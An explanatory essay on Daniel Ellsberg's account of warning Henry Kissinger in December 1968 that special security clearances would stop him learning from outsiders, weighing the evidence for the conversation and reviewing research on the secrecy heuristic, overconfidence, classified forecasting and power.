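# Daniel Ellsberg on secrecy, security clearances and the warning to Henry Kissinger

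## The 1968 conversation and the evidence for it

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American defence analyst who in 1971 gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a 7,000-page top secret study of US decisions on Vietnam from 1945 to 1968. Two and a half years earlier, when he still had access to some of the government's most closely held information, he met Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg says he warned Kissinger that access to very secret information would soon make it hard for him to learn from anyone who lacked it. People now quote the warning when discussing AI companies that keep their strongest systems secret. The text they quote is Ellsberg's own account of the conversation, published in his memoir, *Secrets* (2002).

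### Ellsberg's career

Ellsberg trained as an economist. He graduated from Harvard in 1952, served as a Marine officer and then joined RAND, a research corporation that worked largely for the US military. A biographical page on his website, *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, dates the move to 1959. As an academic, he studied how people make decisions when they are uncertain, and at RAND he applied this to the decision to start a nuclear war.

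In August 1964 Ellsberg moved to the Pentagon as special assistant to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence close to the secretary, Robert McNamara. The first cables he read there included reports that North Vietnamese boats were attacking American destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf. No such attack had happened, and even that day the commander at the scene had doubts. In a 1998 interview with Harry Kreisler, which Guernica later excerpted, Ellsberg recalled that President Johnson nonetheless told Congress the evidence was unequivocal. By then, Ellsberg said, he had read tens of thousands of classified pages and could compare them with what officials told the public.

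Ellsberg spent 1965 to 1967 in Vietnam, first on the team of Edward Lansdale, a veteran of CIA operations there, and then as an assistant to the deputy ambassador. He travelled to 38 of the country's 43 provinces. He returned home because of hepatitis, and RAND rehired him and assigned him to the historical study that became the Pentagon Papers.

Ellsberg became famous for what he did after the talk with Kissinger. He began copying the study in October 1969, according to Democracy Now!'s *The World's Most Dangerous Man* (2002). He first took it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, with little result, and then to the *New York Times*, which started publishing it in June 1971. The government charged him with espionage and theft. The court dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, which included a White House team's break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

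### How clearances work

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. The United States had three levels in 1968, as it does now: confidential, secret and top secret. To see a particular file, the holder of a clearance must also need the information for their work.

Special clearances restrict access further. Each one covers a separate body of secrets, such as the intelligence gathered by one method, and an official with top secret clearance cannot see any of it without the extra permission. Ellsberg calls these clearances "higher than top secret". Strictly speaking, they narrow access within the existing levels rather than add a fourth, but his phrase describes well enough how they feel to someone who has just received them.

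Outsiders also may not know that these clearances exist. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review of the memoir, mentions officials whose clearances had classified names. A person with an ordinary top secret clearance therefore cannot work out how much he is missing, or which of his colleagues know more than he does. Those colleagues have to hide both the information and the fact that they have it.

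Lansdale was good at keeping secrets. *Kissinger and Ellsberg in Vietnam* (Bass, 2021) describes the long evenings Ellsberg spent in Saigon listening to him reminisce. However much Lansdale drank, he never mentioned Operation Mongoose, his failed attempt to have Fidel Castro killed. Ellsberg was surprised to learn about it later.

Ellsberg had also seen special material affect his own reading. His first job at the Pentagon was to read all the cable traffic on Vietnam, and there was far too much of it. According to Bass, he used the classification to decide what deserved his time, cutting down to the secret documents, then to the top secret ones, and then to the specially restricted ones.

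Kissinger was older than Ellsberg and would soon be far more powerful, but he had much less experience with special clearances. He had consulted for the government for years and had handled top secret papers, but Bass writes that when the two men met in Vietnam, Ellsberg held more clearances than Kissinger had yet obtained.

### The meetings at the Hotel Pierre

Kissinger had taken advice from Ellsberg before. On a visit to Saigon as a consultant to the American ambassador, he asked Ellsberg how he could learn quickly. Ellsberg told him to skip the official briefings, never to question a man in front of his boss, and to look for people who spoke Vietnamese and traveled in the countryside. Unlike most visitors, Kissinger followed this advice. Ellsberg dates the conversation to October 1965, while Bass says the two men met in July 1966. Kissinger made more than one trip, so both may be right.

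On 8 November 1968, three days after Nixon's election, Kissinger spoke at RAND's offices in California. He told the audience that he had learned more from Ellsberg than from anyone else in Vietnam. He also said that Nixon was not fit to be president. A few weeks later he accepted a job offer from Nixon.

Kissinger then needed a paper on Vietnam for the first meeting of the National Security Council in January, and he asked RAND's president, Harry Rowen, to have one written. Rowen proposed Ellsberg. Kissinger agreed, but his one worry was Ellsberg's "discretion". Fred Iklé, the head of RAND's social science department, passed this on and explained that Kissinger had profited from Ellsberg's frankness in Saigon but saw things differently now that he was on the government's side. Ellsberg writes that this astonished him.

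He had misgivings of his own, because the paper had to lay out a range of options even-handedly and he thought some of them were dangerous traps. He took the job partly to make sure that the case against escalation got a full hearing. He refused to include any option that used nuclear weapons. He spent more than a week in Washington, reading cables and talking to officials such as Morton Halperin, who soon afterwards joined Kissinger's staff. He then gave the final draft to RAND's typists on the afternoon of Christmas Eve, and flew to New York with Rowen and Iklé on Christmas Day. Kissinger received the paper that evening at the Hotel Pierre, which he and Nixon were using as their offices until the inauguration.

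The next morning Ellsberg and Kissinger went through its twenty-seven pages page by page. Rowen and Iklé were not in the room, but Kissinger had invited Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist known for his work on bargaining, who had advised Ellsberg on his doctoral thesis. Schelling asked more questions than Kissinger. He objected that the paper contained no strategy that Ellsberg believed would win the war. Ellsberg answered that there was no such strategy. Schelling then pointed out that there was nothing in the paper about threats, and Ellsberg, who had studied threats under him, had to admit the gap. Kissinger finally asked how anyone could conduct diplomacy without a threat of escalation, and Ellsberg went away to write a threat option.

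Ellsberg saw Kissinger again on 27 December, and this time they discussed a list of questions at the back of the paper. Ellsberg wanted the new president to send such questions to several agencies at once, with a short deadline, so that the agencies could not agree on a common answer and hide their disagreements. Kissinger liked this and told him to expand the list, which became National Security Study Memorandum 1 (NSSM-1). Kissinger was in no hurry to end the conversation, and Ellsberg used the time to warn him what special clearances would do to him.

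Kissinger did not interrupt. Ellsberg had feared that the speech might seem patronising, but he thought Kissinger listened soberly and did not take it that way. He also thought the warning had come too early to sink in, because Kissinger did not have the clearances yet.

TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets*, a post on a computer security blog, introduces the passage by saying that Ellsberg approached Kissinger at a party. The memoir mentions no party. The mistake makes the warning sound like a stranger's unprompted lecture, when it came at the end of two days' work, from an adviser whom Kissinger had just asked to do more. It also came directly after a discussion of how a president's own agencies can mislead him. An ellipsis near the end of the blog's excerpt removes the sentence in which Ellsberg says that he had thought the speech through beforehand, which is a more serious fault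 for judging the evidence.

### How reliable the account is

The occasion for the conversation is fairly well established. *Why I Did It!* (Klausner and Hohenstein, 1973), an interview in the magazine *Reason*, mentions in its introduction that Ellsberg coordinated a set of Vietnam options for Kissinger in late 1968 and then prepared NSSM-1. It appeared while Kissinger was in office and Ellsberg was on trial, so Kissinger could have denied it. Bass also describes two days of briefing at the Pierre. He had spent time with Ellsberg at home, so his version may not be independent of Ellsberg's own account. However, he also cites a witness to Kissinger's talk at RAND, who remembered its opening as a "love fest" of praise for Ellsberg.

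The dates vary slightly between sources. The Nation puts Kissinger's request in 1969, and UMass Amherst's online exhibit *Travels with Vann* puts it in January of that year, under a heading about NSSM-1. The exhibit may have merged the options paper with the memorandum that grew out of it. Ellsberg's December dates make better sense because Kissinger wanted the paper for a meeting in January.

The evidence for the speech is much weaker. Ellsberg published it thirty-four years after the event, as a direct quotation of more than five hundred words, and he mentions no recording or note made at the time. He later put extra endnotes to the memoir online. Five of them concern the chapter on the Hotel Pierre, including one on Schelling's point about threats, but none gives a source for the warning. The memoir also doesn't say that Schelling or anyone else was in the room on the 27th.

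Ellsberg says he had prepared the speech and had long hoped to give it to someone about to enter the world of classified information. This partly supports his account, because people remember the substance of something they have rehearsed far better than casual talk. But someone who has gone over a speech many times, before and after giving it, may no longer be able to separate what he said that morning from what he had planned to say or later wished he had said. The quoted version is therefore not reliable as a transcript.

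An earlier account of the warning would help a good deal, but none has come to light. Ellsberg gave a great many interviews from 1971 onwards, and one of them may contain one. In the part of the Kreisler interview that Guernica printed, he talks about his staff work for Kissinger and how exciting it was, but does not mention the warning. The closest passage is from an interview with the broadcaster Studs Terkel, published in 1972, which Bass quotes. In it, Ellsberg describes his Pentagon superiors as men "addicted to the flow of secret information", who knew they could lose it within minutes if they made a wrong move. The passage is about the thrill of access and the fear of losing it, not whether insiders can still learn from outsiders. It does show that he was already thinking about how secrets affect the people who hold them within four years of the meeting, and thirty years before the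 memoir.

No account by Kissinger, Schelling or Halperin has turned up either. Ellsberg clearly consulted Halperin later about this period, because the online endnotes quote Halperin on Kissinger's "one absolute working principle", which was to find out what Nixon wanted and then recommend it. The endnotes include nothing from Halperin about the warning, but that means little, since he was not there and Ellsberg does not claim to have told him.

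The Nation's reviewer questions Ellsberg's understanding of his relations with other people, and takes the chief example from this episode. Ellsberg was astonished that Kissinger worried about his discretion, and writes that nobody had questioned it in ten years. Yet the same memoir says that in 1964 he told a State Department official about a highly restricted series of cables, after which McNaughton said he had orders to fire Ellsberg. The next year Ellsberg opened a binder reserved for McNaughton's eyes, which McNaughton had specifically told him to leave alone, and McNaughton moved him to another office.

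The reviewer could have used more material. Ellsberg admits in the same chapter that he had leaked to a *New York Times* reporter in March 1968, and adds only that he did not think Kissinger knew. In his online endnotes, he writes that the Pentagon's chief security investigator had named him as the source by the end of that month and urged his prosecution. Bass adds that McNaughton and Lansdale scolded Ellsberg for leaving secret papers out of the safe. Bass also thinks Ellsberg turned against the war later than he likes to admit, and cites a May 1967 memo in which Ellsberg called for a more serious effort to destroy the communists' provincial forces.

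So Ellsberg was a poor judge of how his superiors saw him, which casts doubt on his impression that Kissinger took the warning seriously and without offence. Ellsberg himself described Kissinger as a skilled flatterer and a good listener, and such a man can sit politely through a speech that makes no impression on him. There is less reason to doubt that Ellsberg gave the speech. Nearly all the embarrassing facts come from Ellsberg himself, which suggests he wasn't trying to make his past look better. The story does flatter him, since it has him foreseeing the failings of a man who later became his enemy, but he says in the speech that he had seen the same effect in himself.

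Ellsberg probably gave Kissinger a warning of this kind on 27 December 1968, but the wording is best read as his finished version of 2002. Details such as the "fifteen or twenty" special clearances, or the two weeks for which a new insider feels like a fool, are his own estimates from experience.

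## How secret information stops an insider from learning

In his warning to Kissinger, recounted in *Secrets*, Ellsberg describes the feelings Kissinger will have once he has his special clearances, the order in which they will come, and roughly how long each stage will last.

### From exhilaration to contempt

A newcomer to secret information is first exhilarated by how much of it arrives at once. Almost as quickly, he feels like a fool, because for years he has published opinions on presidents' decisions without knowing that the presidents had this information, which he now assumes shaped those decisions. He also thinks of the officials and consultants he mixed with for a decade, who had the information all along and never revealed that they did.

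Ellsberg said this feeling would last about two weeks. By then the newcomer would be reading secret intelligence every day and would have forgotten ever working without it. He would notice only that he had it and most people didn't, and would conclude that those people were fools. He would need another two or three years to learn that the secret material leaves out a great deal, is often wrong, and can mislead him as badly as the *New York Times* can. An official who served a single four-year term would not learn this until at least halfway through it.

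The insider goes wrong when he moves from "I was a fool" to "they are fools". Both judgements assume that the secret information is good and relevant to the question at hand, and he cannot know whether it is after two weeks of reading it.

Sometimes, though, the insider does know better. On 3 November 1964 Americans elected President Johnson to a full term, and most of them thought they were voting against a wider war in Vietnam. Ellsberg spent that day at the State Department, at the first meeting of a group planning how to widen it. A journalist who wrote that Johnson would not bomb North Vietnam was missing the decisive fact, which was what the government intended to do. But the secret cables did not settle whether bombing would work. McNamara was convinced that it was essential, while McNaughton and Ellsberg, who worked for him, doubted it.

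### Why the insider stops listening

For years, until he sees the limits of his secret information, the insider finds it very hard to learn from outsiders. When one of them gives him advice, he asks himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?"

Suppose an outsider says that a bombing campaign will fail, and the insider has read a secret report on the enemy's fuel stocks. To use the advice well, the insider has to work out how the outsider reached that view, which parts of the reasoning the report would change, and what the outsider would then conclude. He has to do this in his head, for every secret that might matter and every person he talks to. Ellsberg called this "torturous" and said that people eventually give it up and just stop listening. He had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

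Telling the outsider about the report and asking him again would be far easier, but the rules forbid it and people are penalized for breaking them. After Ellsberg mentioned a restricted series of cables to a State Department official in 1964, McNaughton's office was no longer allowed its own copy. McNaughton had to read the cables in McNamara's office, on a clipboard he could not take away.

The insider has a good reason to start asking the question, because he should discount advice that rests on something he knows to be false. But a lot of advice doesn't rest on anything secret. Someone who has driven the roads of a Vietnamese province may know which villages the government controls after dark, and a special clearance is unlikely to change that. The insider loses this advice too, because he would have to go through the same exhausting exercise to tell it apart from the rest.

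Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting the insider. In 1969 Ellsberg drew on volumes of the Pentagon Papers in his safe at RAND to make general claims about how presidents make decisions. His colleagues found some of these claims implausible, and he could not cite the study in reply. Some of the patterns puzzled him too, and he wanted other researchers to test explanations for them. Rowen kept asking for more people to have access, but Halperin and Leslie Gelb, who had edited the study, agreed to only two more. Ellsberg had held special clearances for years, and he still wanted help from people who could not see what he saw. This fits his timetable, since he was long past the two or three years, and it means that the damage need not be permanent.

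Having to lie also keeps the insider from learning. Because he must hide what he knows, he deals with an outsider "only from the point of view of what you want him to believe". He manipulates the outsider and stops trying to assess what the man has to say. In a later essay, *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg writes that anyone who promises to keep a secret really well is also promising to lie when necessary, even to friends. His example is Tony Russo, a close friend at RAND who later helped him copy the Pentagon Papers. Russo had a top secret clearance and had heard of the study, and he asked several times whether Ellsberg knew anyone who had worked on it. Ellsberg told him no. He writes that the lie came easily because lying had long been part of the job.

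The half of the argument about lying is weaker. Diplomats mislead each other about some things and listen closely about others, and Ellsberg lied to colleagues at RAND about the study while wishing he could have their opinion of it. Lying probably does most harm to an insider who is already tired of guessing what an outsider would say if he knew more. The insider then has little reason to talk to the outsider except to give him the impression he wants him to have.

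Ellsberg ended the warning with Circe, the sorceress in Homer's *Odyssey* who gives travellers a potion and turns them into swine. He chose her because the men on her island, as he put it, lost the power of human speech and could not help one another find the way home. He had just told Kissinger that he might become "something like a moron", but the comparison with Circe's victims is more exact, because a clever man can stay clever and still stop learning if he can no longer talk honestly with people who know things he doesn't. The comparison also allows for secrets being enjoyable to receive, as the potion is to drink. In Homer, Odysseus escapes because the god Hermes gives him a protective herb beforehand, and Ellsberg later described his talk with Kissinger as an attempt to inoculate him.

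### Deception and overwork

The memoir's second chapter, *Cold Warrior, Secret Keeper*, covers Ellsberg's first months at the Pentagon under McNaughton. He saw there how easily officials fooled Congress, the press and the public, and he respected all three less as a result. That made it easier for him to accept the deception and take part in it. The deception kept outsiders ignorant of the real issues, and their ignorance then seemed to justify leaving those issues to insiders.

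One morning, just before eight, McNaughton came back from McNamara's office with the news that an American spy drone had gone down in China. McNamara was meeting the press at half past eight. "We have ten minutes to write six alternative lies for him," McNaughton said. He and Ellsberg wrote as fast as they could. The lies they suggested included that the plane wasn't American, that it belonged to the Chinese Nationalists, that it was an experimental drone that had gone off course, and that it had been taking weather readings. McNamara liked the lies and asked for four more in five minutes.

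Ellsberg suggested that McNamara say "no comment", because the Chinese could probably disprove any of the stories and the reporters were sick of lies. McNamara did, to McNaughton's amazement, and a reporter afterwards called it refreshing. But Ellsberg had guessed that the reporters would take the phrase as a hint of secret intelligence work and leave the matter alone. Usually a "no comment" led to more questions, and officials then had to lie. Even when Ellsberg thought carefully about what the reporters knew, he did so to predict what they would accept.

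Francis Bator, a Harvard professor who had been Johnson's deputy national security assistant, had felt the same way about outsiders. Kinsley's May 1970 report for the Harvard Crimson, *I think we have a very unhappy colleague-on-leave tonight*, quotes him as saying that he used to see Congress as a nuisance at best, and often as "the enemy".

Overwork also shut outsiders out. When Ellsberg asked to see everything on Vietnam, he got about twelve feet of paper a day, and Vietnam was only one of dozens of problems on McNaughton's desk. McNaughton would spend thirty-five minutes on a pile of papers, push it away, put his hands to the sides of his head and turn to the next pile. Within forty-eight hours in October 1964, China tested its first nuclear weapon, Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in Moscow and Britain changed its government. Ellsberg went to the meeting on the first two because, as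 he recalled, McNaughton was busy with a covert operation in the Congo.

An official who works seventy hours a week has little time for outsiders, even if he respects them and has nothing to hide. New officials tend to get the clearances, the workload and the need to deceive at the same time, so it is hard to tell from Ellsberg's experience how much of the change he warned about comes from the secrets.

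### Asking rival agencies the same questions

At the meeting where he warned Kissinger, Ellsberg had just proposed a remedy for a related problem, the false certainty of official advice. A president normally put a question only to the agency responsible for the subject. Other agencies might know better, but bureaucratic custom kept them from saying so. The president therefore got one answer, often a poor one, that sounded far more certain than it should have. For example, Ellsberg thought the CIA's estimates of Vietcong strength were better than the generals' until the agency gave in to the military in 1967.

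Asking rival agencies the same questions at the same time would get round this problem. Ellsberg accepted that no president could forbid agencies to coordinate as a general rule, because they cannot work without it, but he thought Nixon could do so once, with a short deadline.

NSSM-1 went out on 21 January 1969, the day after Nixon's inauguration. The text is in *Vietnam, January 1969–July 1970*, a volume of the US government's published diplomatic records. Kissinger asked for "a separate response" from each of six sources: the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the embassy in Saigon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the American military command in Vietnam. The responses were due by 10 February and had to discuss the uncertainties and other possible readings of the evidence. Kissinger did not expressly forbid the six to consult one another, and he gave the purpose as "an agreed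 evaluation", which is odd for an exercise meant to bring out disagreement.

Ellsberg had written nearly all the questions, and he knew where the disputes were. At the end of 1968 the military classed 76.3 per cent of South Vietnam's population as relatively secure under its rating system. One question was how the agencies regarded hamlets graded C, the largest category, and what share of rural people lived with a significant Vietcong presence. An agency could hardly answer that without showing how much the 76.3 per cent figure depended on the grading.

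The replies ran to more than five hundred pages, and Ellsberg returned to Washington in February to read them all. The Joint Chiefs, the military commands and the Saigon embassy were fairly hopeful. The CIA, the civilians in the Defense Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau were much less so. Sorting whole agencies into camps would be "somewhat misleading", according to the official summary, because they shifted from issue to issue. Some departments were also divided internally. The State Department's intelligence bureau and its East Asia bureau, for example, disagreed about what a defeat in Vietnam would mean for the rest of Southeast Asia.

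The best-known result concerns pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under South Vietnamese government control. About 4.15 million people lived in contested or Vietcong-controlled areas. The optimists' estimates implied that pacifying these areas would take 8.3 years, and the pessimists' implied 13.4 years, if it happened at all. Marder (1972) reported both figures in the *Washington Post* thirty years before the memoir appeared, so they do not depend on Ellsberg's memory. Ellsberg thought the gap made little practical difference, and he was surely right, since even the optimists' estimate meant the war would last until 1977.

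He cared more about the points on which everyone agreed. South Vietnam's forces could not cope alone with both the Vietcong and a sizeable North Vietnamese army, then or in the foreseeable future. The enemy could replace its losses as fast as the Americans inflicted them, and it largely determined how many casualties both sides suffered. The CIA noted that fewer than one in a hundred of nearly two million small-unit operations over two years had made contact with the enemy.

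NSSM-1 could teach a new president in two months part of what Ellsberg thought took an insider two or three years to learn. Everyone who answered had access to secret information, and they still disagreed about some of the most basic facts of the war, so the president could see how much that information left uncertain. But Kissinger had put the questions only to insiders, so the answers could make him less sure of his information without making him more willing to listen to outsiders.

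The questions also kept the agencies busy while Kissinger moved control of foreign policy into the White House, a use Ellsberg did not foresee. When Ellsberg proposed further studies, including one on how much harm American bombing and artillery were doing to civilians, Kissinger said, "We've had enough questions for now." None of the studies took place. In January 1971, at a conference at MIT, Ellsberg publicly asked Kissinger how many people in Indochina his policy would kill over the next twelve months. Kissinger called the question cleverly worded, asked Ellsberg what his alternatives were, and gave no figure.

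### Kissinger in August 1970

At the end of August 1970 Ellsberg visited Kissinger at San Clemente, Nixon's base in California. Kissinger said he had half an hour. He had been in office for nineteen months, so by Ellsberg's timetable he would not yet have discovered the limits of secret information.

Ellsberg first described what he took to be Nixon's secret strategy for the war, but Kissinger declined to discuss it. Ellsberg then asked about the Pentagon Papers. The White House had a copy, but Kissinger hadn't read it. Ellsberg urged him to read at least the summaries, which ran to about sixty pages. Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from the study. "After all, we make decisions very differently now," he said.

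Kissinger then complained about a group of Harvard professors, most of them old colleagues, who had come to protest the American invasion of Cambodia that spring. He thought it presumptuous of them to judge a policy when they knew so little about policy making from the inside. "They never had the clearances," he said. Ellsberg took this as proof that Kissinger had "drunk deep of Circe's potion".

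The statement was largely untrue of the professors. Kinsley's *12 Professors Visit Capitol Hill Along Their Road to Damascus* lists who went. Besides Bator, who had previously held part of Kissinger's portfolio, the group included Dwight Eisenhower's chief science adviser, a former aide to Harry Truman and an adviser to both Kennedy and Johnson. Ernest May, a historian who had worked for the Defense Department, was one of the two people Gelb and Halperin had added to the access list for the Pentagon Papers. Some of the others had no such background. The political theorist Michael Walzer, for example, said he had only ever come to Washington to picket the White House. But Bator could hardly have done his old job without special clearances, and Kissinger must have known that.

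Ellsberg may have misremembered this. He writes that the professors came to resign together as government consultants, but Kinsley quotes one of them saying that evening that many had not yet decided whether to resign. Kissinger may also have said something less sweeping than the sentence Ellsberg remembered.

Kinsley's report of the May meeting offers better support for Ellsberg, because it comes from the professors themselves and dates from the same month. They insisted on keeping the conversation on the record. Kinsley writes that Kissinger told them he could explain the invasion to their satisfaction if they let him speak off the record. He evidently believed, or wanted them to believe, that they objected because they lacked information. But their main objection didn't depend on any secret. They were alarmed at how Nixon had reached the decision, apparently without consulting his secretaries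 of state and defence, and Bator doubted that Kissinger could control a process that Johnson's advisers had failed to control.

The Pentagon Papers are harder to fit into the theory, because they were top secret and Kissinger could read them whenever he liked. His stated reason for dismissing them was that his own administration did things differently. One could argue that a man with special clearances looks down on anything merely top secret, but Kissinger did not give that as his reason.

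Ellsberg pointed out that Walt Rostow, who had held Kissinger's post under Johnson, had also had clearances. Kissinger replied that Rostow was a fool. Ellsberg then mentioned Rostow's predecessor, McGeorge Bundy. Kissinger said Bundy was not a fool but had "no sense of policy". Both men had seen the government's most secret material, but Kissinger thought he had no more to learn from them than from the professors.

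Clearances therefore cannot be the whole cause. On the next page, Ellsberg offers a broader explanation: Kissinger could no more learn from a former colleague's failure than Republicans could learn from Democrats, or Americans from the French. Even without secret information, people in power often think their predecessors failed because they were less able. Special clearances may well have made Kissinger worse in this respect, and they gave him an easy way to dismiss the professors, but he found other reasons to dismiss Rostow and Bundy.

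## What research shows about secrecy, confidence and accuracy

Kissinger dismissed Rostow and Bundy even though both had read the government's most secret material, so it is unclear how much of what Ellsberg described comes from secrecy. Psychologists have tested parts of his argument separately: whether people value information more because it is secret, whether extra information makes them overconfident, whether classified access improves forecasts, and whether power alone makes people ignore advice. None of these studies follows officials before and after they receive clearances, which would test his argument directly.

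### The secrecy heuristic

Ellsberg's newcomer assumes that the material must be good because so few people are allowed to see it. Psychologists call this the secrecy heuristic, the tendency to judge information as better because it is labelled secret. The name comes from *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), which reports three experiments. In the first, people recommending which foreign political candidates to favour gave secret information more weight than public information.

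The other two experiments, which the researchers described in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, used real government documents. One used two policy papers from 1995, by the State Department and the National Security Council, which took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the paper described as classified was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was. In the last experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. People who believed it had been secret thought it was more accurate and useful, and that the council had acted more wisely.

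The wording was the same under either label, so only the label can explain the difference in ratings, which was small. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that in the second experiment, the average rating on a scale from 1 to 11 was 7.46 for information labeled secret and 6.93 for information labeled public. A comment under the post gives a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between people's ratings of the information and of the decision. Together, these two figures imply a sample of only about fifty people.

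Another commenter, signing as Dick Heuer, objected that nobody had shown the preference to be a mistake. If this was Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who wrote the standard book on how analysts go wrong, the objection is surprising, but it is a good one. The experiments show only that people use the label as a clue to accuracy. Secret reports may well be more accurate than newspapers on average, and in that case the label is a sensible clue for someone who has nothing else to go on.

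Intelligence analysts usually have better clues to accuracy than a classification level. In two experiments reported in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked just over fifty professional analysts how likely pieces of information were to be accurate. The analysts saw only a grade for the source's reliability, a grade for the information's credibility and a classification level, without the text of the information itself. The grades made a large difference to their judgments, while the classification made no significant difference. The samples were too small to exclude a modest effect, and judging ratings without text is unlike an analyst's normal work. Still, this is the closest test on people who work with secrets, and it does not support the idea that a classification label makes them overrate information. It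 might have that effect on a new official without an analyst's training.

People inside the intelligence system complain of a bias towards secrets. A short 2021 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, describes a strong preference for classified over open sources, "at times to the detriment of accuracy". A specialist in open sources writes in Lawfare that agencies tend to treat information as valuable only once it is classified. Neither piece measures the preference, which may result as much from budgets and careers as from how people judge the evidence.

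### More information and more confidence

A special clearance also gives people much more to read. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students a case history of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man and said how confident they were. They got 26 per cent right after the first instalment and 28 per cent after the last, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Their average confidence rose from 33 per cent to 53 per cent.

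Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, relies on a similar experiment by Paul Slovic. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts that a racing chart might contain, such as the weight a horse would carry. Each picked the five he would most want to know, then the ten, twenty and forty. Slovic then gave them real data from forty past races, with the horses' names removed, and they predicted every race four times, with more of their chosen facts each time. On average, the extra facts did not make their predictions more accurate. Two handicappers improved, three got worse and three stayed the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident.

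Neither study involved secrets, and Slovic's design limited how much extra information could help, because each man received the facts he valued most at the start. A secret report, by contrast, could be the most useful thing an official reads. Heuer allows for this by distinguishing further detail on a matter the analyst has already considered, which mostly adds confidence, from news that a crucial fact has changed, which can make the judgement more accurate. Ellsberg's twelve feet of paper a day contained both kinds, but surely far more of the first.

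### Forecasting with and without classified access

If secret information is as valuable as new insiders believe, people who have it should predict world events better than people who don't. During the 2010s, the US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in which employees with clearances traded contracts on future events, and each contract's price served as the estimated probability. Over part of the same period, the agencies' research arm funded a public forecasting tournament. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* describes the tournament from the perspective of one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers without classified access.

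Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the intelligence market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that both groups had answered. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The intelligence market scored 0.23, while the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining its volunteers' forecasts scored 0.15, about 35 per cent lower.

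The winning method in this comparison drew on the wider pool of volunteers, not only on its most accurate members, the "superforecasters", and part of its lead came from how it weighted and combined their answers. The result therefore doesn't show that superforecasters beat intelligence officers by 30 per cent, as people often claim. A fairer comparison is between the project's own prediction market and the intelligence agencies' market, since both sides used the same kind of tool. The two markets did about equally well, and classified access gave no visible advantage on these questions.

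The result is limited because the intelligence employees were volunteers who traded alongside their ordinary work, and they made few trades. The questions also needed answers that everyone could check by a fixed date, and secret information may help little with many such questions. It should help most when a government is hiding a decision it has already made, as Johnson's was on election day in 1964.

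Comparisons with the market also don't establish how good ordinary intelligence reports are. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts estimate the probability implied by each of 41 reports on more than thirty regions. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these estimates. But the analysts had first written down their own forecasts, and their estimates closely followed them, so it is uncertain how far the estimates' accuracy reflects the reports. The analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's before they read the reports and marginally more accurate afterwards. Reading the reports therefore brought a small gain, though five readers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

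Better evidence on the reports themselves partly contradicts Ellsberg. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score the 2,013 that used words such as "likely". The forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the wording implied. Where the analysts erred, they were too cautious. So people can work with secrets every day without becoming overconfident. But these analysts had to put their own or their office's name to judgements that a superior might later hold against them, which gave them a good reason for caution that Kissinger, as a reader of such reports, did not have.

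Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that the US intelligence agencies do not systematically check how accurate their estimates were. Without such a record, each official has to discover the reports' failures one at a time, which may be why Ellsberg thought learning their limits took two or three years. The agencies' internal prediction market did track accuracy, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies made almost no use of it in their reporting.

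### Power as a rival explanation

A national security adviser gains power on the same day as access to secrets, and power alone has a similar effect. See and colleagues (2011) ran four studies. In the first, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. Those who reported more power were rated as worse at taking advice. In the other three, people made an estimate, saw someone else's and could then revise their own. Those with more power moved less towards the advice, apparently because they were more confident, and in the last study their final answers were also less accurate. In two of the studies the researchers created the difference in power, so the effect was not just due to people who ignore advice getting promoted.

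Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) varied whether the adviser was an expert or a novice. People who felt little or no power gave more weight to the expert, while people who felt powerful discounted both about equally. The researchers traced this partly to competitiveness. When they led people who felt powerful to see the adviser as a partner, those people preferred the expert.

None of the participants in these experiments had secret information, so secrecy cannot have caused the effect. The finding about experts closely fits Kissinger, who dismissed both the professors and his own predecessors.

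Power does not explain everything either. Ellsberg said he had seen the change in himself as a Pentagon assistant with plenty of secrets and little authority. Being close to powerful men may have been enough to make him feel important, but he blamed the clearances. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing junior staff who hold special clearances with powerful people who hold none, such as state governors. If the junior staff listened to outsiders no worse than their uncleared colleagues did, that would be evidence against Ellsberg's explanation.

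### When an insider should discount advice

Sometimes the insider should give an outsider's advice less weight, and simple arithmetic can show how much less. In an invented example, an outsider who knows a country well thinks a policy there has a 1 in 5 chance of success. The insider has a secret report that is twice as likely to exist if the policy will succeed as if it will fail.

A chance of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4. If the report is independent of everything the outsider relied on, the insider should double the odds. That gives 2 to 4, or a chance of 1 in 3. The insider is right to be more optimistic than the outsider, but the policy will probably still fail.

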